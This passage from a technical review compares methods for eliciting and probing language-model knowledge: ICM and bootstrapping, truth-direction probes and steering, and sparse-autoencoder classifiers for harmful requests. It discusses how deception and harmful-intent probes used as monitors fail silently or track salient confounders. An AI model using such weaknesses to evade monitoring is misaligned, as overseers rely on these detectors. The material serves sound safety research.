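These results all come from training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 more points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size. Their explanation is that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, while these methods only bring out what it already knows.

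### Problems with the comparison

Shrivastava and colleagues compared their own runs of the simple methods with ICM scores taken from the original paper, whose prompts ended in a stray space. Llama models usually treat a word and the space before it as one token, so after a prompt that ends in a space they tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly without examples and more with random examples, so ICM might also have scored higher with a clean prompt. The stray space may also have lowered the original baseline scores. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% without examples, compared with the roughly 65% that Wen and colleagues reported. That leaves a gap of only about 3 points for any method to close.

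The researchers could not reproduce the original paper's scores for ICM, so they used the published ones. When they ran the official code with settings that the original team confirmed, the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 claims. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. Stopping at the peak would have given higher accuracy, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which ICM is supposed to work without.

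The TruthfulQA scores have a different problem, because the consistency rule there uses the correct labels. The code forces two answers to the same question to share a label if their correct labels match, and to have different labels if they don't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule requires these answers to be labeled all true or all false, so a model that is sure London is wrong can label the others correctly without judging them separately. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule for comparability, so it inflates the scores of their consistent methods too. The rule probably doesn't account for most of ICM's 90.9%, since Wen and colleagues found only moderately worse results on TruthfulQA without any consistency rule, but it keeps that score from being a clean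 measure of what a model can do without labels.

### How much of bootstrapping is coherence?

Bootstrapping may be less independent of ICM's principle than it looks. The model chooses each new label to fit the labels already in the prompt, which tends to make the whole set more mutually predictable even though nobody calculates a score. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, put this in mathematical terms. They define the coherence of a set of labels as

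$$\chi = \sum_n \log P(y_n \mid x_n,\, \text{the labels before } y_n)$$

$\chi$ differs from mutual predictability only in that the model predicts each label from the earlier ones instead of from all the others. If the order of examples doesn't affect the model's predictions, $\chi$ is the log of the probability the model gives to the whole set of labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a simple form of bootstrapping approximately samples sets of labels in proportion to that probability. The approximation gets worse the more strictly one requires the single most coherent set, which is what ICM looks for.

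So the near-tie between ICM and bootstrapping resembles the one between CCS and principal components. It is good evidence that ICM's search isn't worth the extra compute, and weaker evidence against coherence. The version of ICM that Wen and colleagues scaled up to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet supports the same conclusion. It labels all the data, fixes contradictions in favour of the most confident prediction, trains on part of the data, relabels the rest and repeats. It never calculates $U$ or rejects a label, so it is very close to bootstrapping with enforced consistency. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

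This explanation fits random labels less well, because they are not coherent. Any gain from them must come from showing the model the task, and on Alpaca that accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

The best evidence that coherence helps comes from comparing equally accurate labels. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to label survey questions with the likely answers of people in a given country or political party. With ICM's labels as examples, a chat model predicted new answers by country with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for labels from the real survey. They then randomly altered ICM's labels to make a set that was equally accurate but less coherent. With these labels, the model's accuracy fell by about eight points, to no better than with no examples. A chat model presumably doesn't need examples to learn the format,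 so that can't explain the difference. The result supports training on coherent labels, but it doesn't show that ICM is the best way to get them, because Mahbub and colleagues did not test bootstrapped labels, which would also be coherent.

More coherence isn't always better. Qiu and colleagues ran a coherence search on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter model, starting from 24.9% accuracy. On average, runs peaked at 45.9% but finished at 35.6%. Picking each run's best round afterwards exaggerates the drop, but Qiu and colleagues also saw some early versions of the search settle on labels that were highly coherent and often wrong. They suggest stopping early, but that again requires finding the peak without labels.

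### Stress tests: features more salient than truth

In the data for both the ICM experiments and the follow-up, about half the claims were true, every claim had a definite answer, and no other feature was more salient than truth. Canavan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the follow-up's, removed these favorable conditions one at a time. They tested prompting with no examples, with random labels, and with bootstrapped labels. They also tested several kinds of probe, including CCS, principal components, and a supervised probe trained only on easy comparisons of numbers. They used bootstrapping rather than ICM because its labels are about as accurate and take much less compute to produce, so any conclusion about how ICM itself would have done is an inference.

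In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem, and the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When a randomly chosen solution was given extra punctuation instead, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when its tense was changed, most stayed within 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

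The same pattern appeared with features that nobody had inserted. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions of every method except ensembles of principal components matched political leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the predictions of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The exception differed between the two datasets, so neither method reliably avoids the problem.

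ICM's second requirement doesn't obviously help here. A model that can recognise left-wing statements can predict one "left-wing" label from the others, so labels that track politics may be just as mutually predictable as labels that track truth.

### Stress tests: one-sided data

A safety team looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples. To simulate this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The imbalance couldn't affect the probe trained on comparing numbers, because it wasn't trained on these sequences. That probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data.

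Scores were already low on balanced data, so imbalance was only part of the problem. In a companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to salient features such as answer length. The data also contain an accidental clue, since a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

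On GSM8K, the effect of imbalance depended on its direction. CCS and principal components did significantly worse than on balanced data when every solution in the training set was correct, as expected, but about as well or better when every solution was wrong. If every solution is wrong, every text ending in "True" is false and every text ending in "False" is true, so subtracting the average of each group, as both methods do, should remove information about truth along with information about the final word. Canavan and colleagues call the result for wrong solutions surprising and don't explain it.

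### Stress tests: questions with no answer

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the maths scores, with equal weight on the two groups:

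$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Here $G$ stands for the maths scores, $P$ for the political scores, and $\mu$ for each group's average. If both groups have a variance of 4 and the same average, the result is 50%, so the method is no more confident about maths than about politics. If the political variance drops to 1, the result rises to 80%.

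Every method that used no correct labels for the task scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths itself. CCS mainly separated maths from politics, while bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One combined many probes, in the hope that at least some would track truth, and the other added training on easy labelled questions to the unsupervised methods. Both helped in some cases, but not reliably.

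### Silent failure

A supervised classifier that has learned the wrong thing usually does badly on held-out examples with correct labels. An unsupervised method is most useful where no such labels exist, so its failures can go unnoticed. Researchers have to judge it by its own internal score or by its performance on tasks that do have labels, and Canavan and colleagues warn that results on benchmarks like GSM8K are likely to overstate how well it works on tasks without them.

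In the failed reproduction of ICM, Shrivastava and colleagues could see accuracy on Alpaca fall from 75% to 46% only because they had correct labels to compare with. Without those, they would have had only the labels ICM produced and a coherence score, which measures how well the labels fit together. Labels that all follow the professor, or all follow a political party, can fit together very well.

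Harder test sets reduce this risk but cannot remove it. Canavan and colleagues caution that a method could pass all of their tests and still meet some other difficulty in real use. They also made the tests easier for unsupervised probes by using the correct labels, as Burns and colleagues did, to choose which end of a probe's direction means "true". Anyone using the probe on questions that people cannot answer would have to choose without those labels, and the wrong choice would reverse every answer.

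## Logistic regression compared with difference in means

When researchers have correct labels, the principled way to find a direction for truth is logistic regression, and the simple way is difference in means, which subtracts one average from another. Logistic regression usually does at least as well at telling true statements from false ones. But researchers often reuse a probe's direction for steering, and difference in means tends to work better for that.

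### The truth-direction experiments

Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with difference in means on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. They used templates to generate most of their statements, including "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They added negated statements, statements joined by "and" or "or", and three messier collections from other researchers. To find where a model represents whether a statement is true, they took a prompt that placed Chicago in Canada and swapped in activations from the same prompt about Toronto, one position and layer at a time. Swaps around the end of the statement changed the model's true-or-false output, so they trained their probes on activations from that region.

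The two methods classified new kinds of statement about equally well, except with the smallest model, where difference in means did worse.

The two methods performed differently in the intervention experiment. Marks and Tegmark asked the model whether Spanish vocabulary statements were true, and added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements. They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", and rescaled the change so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. For example, if the difference averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, an intervention that raises the average for false statements to 0.3 scores 0.7.

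| Training text | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

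Marks and Tegmark also ran the reverse experiment, subtracting the direction to make true statements look false. Across both experiments and both models, difference in means had the larger effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons that used true and false statements for training. Both exceptions were on the 70-billion-parameter model, where many of the gaps were small. CCS did no better than difference in means on the 13-billion-parameter model either, scoring 0.31 and 0.08 on the two training sets that supplied contrast pairs.

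The last row of the table complicates the result. Its training text consisted of passages ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, rather than factual statements. Probes trained on this text were poor at classifying true and false statements, and did worse than chance on some datasets, yet the difference-in-means direction steered the model almost as well as a truth direction. Truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so steering towards probable text could look like steering towards truth. The experiment is good evidence that difference in means finds directions that affect the model's verdict, but weaker evidence that those directions represent truth.

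### Why the best classifier points elsewhere

Suppose again that an activation has only two numbers. True statements average (1, 0) and false ones average (−1, 0), so the difference in means is $\delta = (2, 0)$. Individual statements scatter around these averages with the covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second number has the same average in both classes, so on its own it is useless for telling them apart. But the 0.8 means that noise tends to push both numbers up or down together, so the second number is a good guide to the noise in the first. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction

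$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.56 \\ -4.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a true statement with activation (−0.5, −1.2), difference in means gives a score of 2 × (−0.5) = −1 and wrongly classifies the statement as false. Logistic regression gives 5.56 × (−0.5) + 4.44 × 1.2 = 2.55 and classifies it as true, because the low second number suggests that noise lowered both numbers. Across all statements, this correction raises accuracy from 84% to 95%.

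The correction makes steering worse. Only the first number varies with truth. A push of length 1 along (2, 0) raises that number by 1, while a push of the same length along (5.56, −4.44) raises it by only 0.78 and also lowers the second number by 0.62.

The correction can also reduce accuracy on new data. If the covariance there is −0.8 instead of 0.8, the accuracy of the logistic regression direction falls to 72%, while difference in means stays at 84%. Marks and Tegmark apply the $\Sigma^{-1}$ correction to difference in means only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. Otherwise they use the uncorrected difference.

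### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had already encountered this problem with brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal is. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The weights are equally large even though the second sensor records no brain signal, so a surgeon who used them to decide where to cut could cut in the wrong place.

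Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter, and they call the way a signal shows up across the sensors an activation pattern. They prove that multiplying a filter $w$ by the covariance of the data, $\Sigma_x$, recovers the pattern, up to a scale factor. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the difference between the class averages adds 1 to the variance of the first number in the earlier example, which gives

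$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 5.56 \\ -4.44 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 7.56 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the direction of the difference in means. Difference in means therefore estimates the pattern, and isn't a cruder way to estimate the filter that logistic regression looks for.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared linear classifiers with difference in means on image-recognition models, using concepts they had inserted into the images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. The linear classifiers were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, but difference in means aligned better with the concept's true direction. They derived the true direction from pairs of images with and without the concept, which is close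 to the definition of a difference in means, so the test probably favoured that method.

### A worst-case argument for the subtraction

In a 2023 post on EleutherAI's blog, Nora Belrose offered a theoretical explanation of Marks and Tegmark's steering results. Belrose assumes that a model reads a concept from its activations $x$ as a weighted sum $\beta \cdot x$ plus a constant, and that the researcher doesn't know the weights $\beta$. The researcher's labels may contain errors or describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses. Belrose requires only that the model's readout predict these labels better than a constant guess does, as measured by a convex loss that never rises when a score moves towards the correct label.

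So $\beta \cdot \delta$ must be positive. If it weren't, the readout's average score for true statements would be no higher than its average for false ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score with its class average cannot increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, since the score for true statements would rise or stay the same and the score for false ones would fall or stay the same. A constant guess would then do at least as well as the readout, which contradicts the assumption.

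Adding a vector $u$ to an activation changes the readout by $\beta \cdot u$. If $u$ points along the difference in means, the readout therefore always moves in the intended direction. If $u$ has any component at right angles to the difference in means, some readout that satisfies the assumption will move in the wrong direction, by an arbitrarily large amount. In the two-number example, $\beta = (1, 2)$ is one such readout. Adding a vector of length 1 along the difference in means raises it by 1, while adding one along the logistic regression direction changes it by 0.78 − 1.25 = −0.47.

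The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, because a readout with tiny weights also satisfies the assumption. The worst case also includes some poor readouts, such as (1, 2), which would classify only about 64% of statements correctly when 95% was possible. If the model had learned the best classifier, the best push would be along the logistic regression direction, which would raise the readout by 7.11 per unit of length, compared with 5.56 for difference in means. So the theorem gives a good reason to use difference in means when the readout is unknown, but it can't show that real models read concepts in a way that makes difference in means the stronger choice.

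Difference in means was already working before the theory came. Four months before Marks and Tegmark's paper, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA with several directions and chose difference in means because it performed best. It raised the benchmark's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's weights and 33.4% for CCS. Researchers could have predicted this ranking ten years earlier from Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns.

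### Steering with equal side effects

These early comparisons didn't hold the size of the push constant. Li and colleagues chose the best strength for each direction separately, and at those strengths difference in means changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much more than the probe's weights did (a divergence of 0.27 compared with 0.06). Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction to move the probe's score from its average on false statements to its average on true ones. A tilted direction needs a shorter push to do this. In the two-number example, logistic regression's push would be (1.22, −0.98) instead of (2, 0) and would move the first number only 61% as far. Some of the large gap on the 13-billion-parameter model may therefore come from the scaling rule.

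*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that, of all fixed vectors added to the activations of undesired answers, the difference in means brings them closest, in squared distance, to the activations of the matching desired answers. This doesn't by itself imply anything about what the model will output. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, difference in means gave the best multiple-choice results on all seven behaviours tested. On refusal, for example, the target answer had an average probability of 87.5% with difference in means and 79.2% with a classifier's direction. But the classifier's vector was much shorter and was never multiplied by more than 3, which may explain some of the gap. On open-ended questions, the classifier's direction did better than difference in means on three of the seven behaviours.

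On multiple-choice questions where the model already preferred the target answer, Im and Li also found that difference in means lowered the probability of that answer by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier's direction raised it by 1 to 12. A vector that corrects the average wrong answer can apparently overshoot when the model already prefers the right one.

The most careful comparison so far is by Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They measured how much each push changed a model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compared directions at the same level of this side effect. They also tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes, given by

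$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the two-number example, $\lambda = 0$ gives the best classifier, whose second weight is −0.8 times its first. The ratio shrinks to −0.4 at $\lambda = 1$ and −0.07 at $\lambda = 10$, so the direction turns towards the difference in means as $\lambda$ grows.

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for difference in means. But for steering towards truthful answers, a direction at or near the best detector had only 21–64% of the effect of difference in means, and no direction in the range they tested beat difference in means by as much as 10%.

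The results for sentiment were less clear. Some intermediate directions steered 27–56% more strongly than difference in means, but when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. In 59 of 60 cases across layers, models and both concepts, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best detecting direction was. They calculated all their directions from the formula, so applying these results to trained logistic regression probes requires a further inference. Still, if the models used the best detecting direction for truth, steering along it should have worked best, but it didn't. Difference in means is also a strong baseline on AxBench, a benchmark for steering.

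### Where difference in means fails

An AUROC as low as 0.60 would rule out difference in means for many monitoring tasks. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests several alternatives to logistic regression for detecting deception, and difference in means is generally the weakest. A probe that uses two dimensions instead of one gives the clearest gains, although even these are slight. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a second truth probe, trained at right angles to the first, still beat chance.

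In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the ranking of the two methods depends on which tokens the probe uses. On two unfamiliar datasets combined, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.72 when it averaged over tokens. With the last token alone, it had 0.57 and difference in means had 0.70. Difference in means reached 0.99 on one of the datasets, where the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the instructions differed, as in the training data. On the other, where the answers themselves were deceptive, no probe exceeded 0.71.

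**Confounded classes.** Difference in means picks up every feature whose average differs between the classes, intended or not. For example, "The city of Beijing is in China" is true, but it also contains two closely associated names. Negated statements reverse this link, since "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false but contains the same names. Adding them raised the steering effect of difference in means on the 70-billion-parameter model from 0.58 to 0.81. Logistic regression can pick up the same confounder, but its effect rose only from 0.55 to 0.61.

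Adding opposite statements doesn't always help. When Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones, the effect on the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 0.71 to 0.26, although the probes became more accurate. They had no explanation, but one possibility is that, in this model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison, so averaging them cancels most of the difference and leaves a short vector. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separate along a common direction, and the effect barely changed.

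The formula $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is optimal only if the noise has the same covariance in both classes. Otherwise, the best boundary is generally curved, and the averages may miss most of what distinguishes the classes. Suppose true statements always score close to 0 along some direction, while false ones score about −5 or 5 equally often. Both averages are 0, so difference in means doesn't detect the distinction, although each score's distance from 0 separates the classes. A linear probe would also miss this. With less extreme data, logistic regression may still find a useful direction that the averages don't show, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out.

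Difference in means can also contain a large component that helps with neither detection nor steering, as Sadeghi and Becker found in Gemma, a Google model. When they removed an instruction from the truthfulness prompts, the steering effect of Gemma's difference in means fell by about two-thirds, and a direction near the best detector then steered 30% more strongly.

Difference in means and logistic regression can both fail on nonlinear concepts. If true statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both classes average (0, 0), and neither method can find a direction that separates them. They can succeed if the model has also computed the combination of the two coordinates separately, as Chinchilla apparently did with the added word "Banana".

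This limit also matters for removing a concept. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI proved that with equal numbers of true and false statements, subtracting $\delta/2$ from every true activation and adding $\delta/2$ to every false one removes all the information a linear classifier could use, with the smallest possible change to the activations. But the edit depends on the label, so it can leave traces that a nonlinear network can learn. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

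## Sparse autoencoders compared with linear probes and random dictionaries

Logistic regression and difference in means can only find a concept that someone has already named and labelled. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find a model's concepts without labels, and some predicted that a detector built from a few of those concepts would be more reliable than an ordinary linear probe.

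### How a sparse autoencoder works

The argument for SAEs starts from superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. A network that needs three features could put them 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 2, the activation is (2, 0). Taking the dot product of this activation with each feature's direction gives 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference, which occurs because the directions are not at right angles. Setting negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0.

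An SAE applies this idea to an activation $x$ whose feature directions nobody knows. Its encoder computes a list of latents $z$, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

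$$\underbrace{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_j |z_j|}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

Suppose the SAE has learned the three directions above and uses them in both the encoder and the decoder. For the activation (2, 0), the latents are 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is just the penalty, 0.2. If the first two features are both present with a strength of 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the latents are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right latents are active but at half the correct strength, so the reconstruction error is 0.25 and the total loss is 0.35. The method therefore depends on few features being present at once.

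Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose activations have 2,304 numbers each. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active latents. TopK, for example, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. After training, researchers label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, often with a language model's help.

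The sparse autoencoder loss measures only how well a few latents can rebuild an activation, so concluding that the latents match the concepts the model itself uses requires a further argument.

### A test on harmful requests

If the latents match the model's concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should generalise well. An ordinary linear probe is "dense", meaning it uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up any cue that happens to separate the training examples. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would give each of these its own latent or small group of latents. A probe limited to those latents would be less able to use irrelevant cues. They thought it might beat a dense probe on OOD data, though they didn't expect it to do so on familiar data.

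They tested this in March 2025 on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. The training data included harmful requests and ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's refusals) to some harmful requests and wrapped some harmful-looking text in a harmless task, such as counting its words. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training.

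The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. A probe using a single latent could not fit even the training set well. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data brought the best single latent close to the dense probe in some cases, but on average it closed only about half the gap. Probes using about 20 latents fitted the training set and were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the OOD set, where Smith and colleagues had hoped for an advantage.

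Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on out-of-distribution data. With fine-tuned SAEs, the gaps were 0.0024 and 0.039. The probes could draw on every latent, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain the gaps. The reconstructions must have left out information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

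The test favoured the baseline in one respect, because when a dense probe scores 0.999, an SAE probe cannot do noticeably better. But Smith and colleagues would have counted even a near-tie as encouraging, and the SAE probes fell short of that.

They offered four possible explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it.
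- The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent misleading cues as well as it represents the relevant concepts, so using only a few latents gives no protection against those cues.

Smith and colleagues guessed that the cause was a mixture of these. Distorted or missing concepts would be training faults that a better SAE might avoid. It would be more serious if harmful intent doesn't break down into a few latents, because safety researchers want to detect concepts of just this kind. Harmful intent may simply be vague and depend on the values of whoever labels the data, though it would then be surprising that a dense probe generalised so well to new jailbreaks.

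If misleading cues were the problem, a researcher could inspect the latents and discard the suspicious ones. Smith and colleagues had already removed some misleading cues from the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they found that only the harmless set contained questions. After finding several such formatting differences between the sets, they removed them.

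Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this cleaning biased the comparison against SAEs, because a dense probe trained on the original data would presumably have used the same cues and generalised less well. The 0.999 is therefore partly due to the SAEs. But they also thought they could probably have found the cues without SAEs, given more time.

### 113 datasets and two toolkits

A single task can be unrepresentative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline came from a front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and repeated the main experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the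 two classes.

With so many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probe will beat the baseline somewhere by luck. A researcher who tries ten SAE probes on a dataset and reports the best test score gives SAEs ten chances to win. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by comparing whole toolkits. They imagined a practitioner who has five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and who picks the one with the best validation score for each dataset and uses only that one on the test data. They then added SAE probes to the toolkit and repeated the process. Any change in the test score shows how much SAE probes would help someone who can't see the test data when choosing a method.

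*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* recounts that SAEs at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When the researchers chose methods by validation score, they could no longer reliably tell which would do better, so the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. This wasn't surprising, since an SAE discards some information and a dense probe with enough examples works well without one. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to be more useful in harder conditions.

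| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkits with and without SAEs | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
| Imbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkits with and without SAEs | No meaningful gain from SAEs |
| Noisy labels | From 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe and logistic regression | Logistic regression better on average |
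| Shifted data | Eight datasets, some with translated text or altered names | One SAE probe and logistic regression | Logistic regression better on average |

In the last two conditions, the validation data would have been a poor guide to the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared single methods directly. In the harder conditions that used toolkits, the practitioner chose SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets, so SAEs had a fair chance to raise the average.

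One of the shifted datasets shows how an SAE probe can fail. The task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and the OOD sentences were in French. An SAE latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French, which suggests that it mostly detected the English phrase rather than the concept in its label.

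Kantamneni and colleagues also asked a language model to rank latents by relevance, to drop the ones that looked spurious. This raised the OOD score by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another, much less than the score had fallen on OOD data. Spurious latents therefore seem to be a smaller problem than relevant latents that don't generalise.

### Would a perfect SAE have won?

A commenter on the lead authors' summary doubted that even an ideal SAE, with one accurate latent for every feature in the model, would do well on this test. Some tasks may need a combination of hundreds of features, while the SAE probes could use at most 128. Others may depend on a feature the model computes at a different layer from the one tested. A dense probe can do reasonably well in both cases by adding up many weak clues. An ideal SAE would still be extremely valuable for working out how the model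 reaches its answers.

One respondent agreed that the results matter little to anyone who wants SAEs only for discovering features, but pointed out that SAEs are much less useful if the concepts they faithfully capture aren't the ones people need. The objection that the experiment used a single layer seems fair, although the same respondent doubted that testing several would make much difference. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence against using current SAEs as classifiers, but weaker evidence about whether their latents match the model's true features.

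### Experiments in which SAE probes did better

Before these negative results, Anthropic's interpretability team had found a slight advantage for SAEs. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) tested classifiers that separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. It used the highest value each latent reached anywhere in the prompt, a procedure called max-pooling, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments read latents only at the last token. With max-pooling, SAE classifiers did about as well as classifiers on raw activations, or slightly better, when the test prompts were synthetic, but raw activations were better on the one human dataset.

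The gap was largest on out-of-distribution data. When Bricken and colleagues translated the prompts into other languages or encoded them, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. This fits the original prediction and is hard to reconcile with the living-room latent. Part of the difference may come from the SAE's training data, which Bricken and colleagues had weighted heavily towards biology. They presented the work as preliminary and described raw activations as a strong baseline.

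Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. Bricken and colleagues had also max-pooled the raw activations, taking the highest value of each separate number. This makes sense for latents, which are supposed to have individual meanings, but single numbers in an activation rarely do. A better baseline is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

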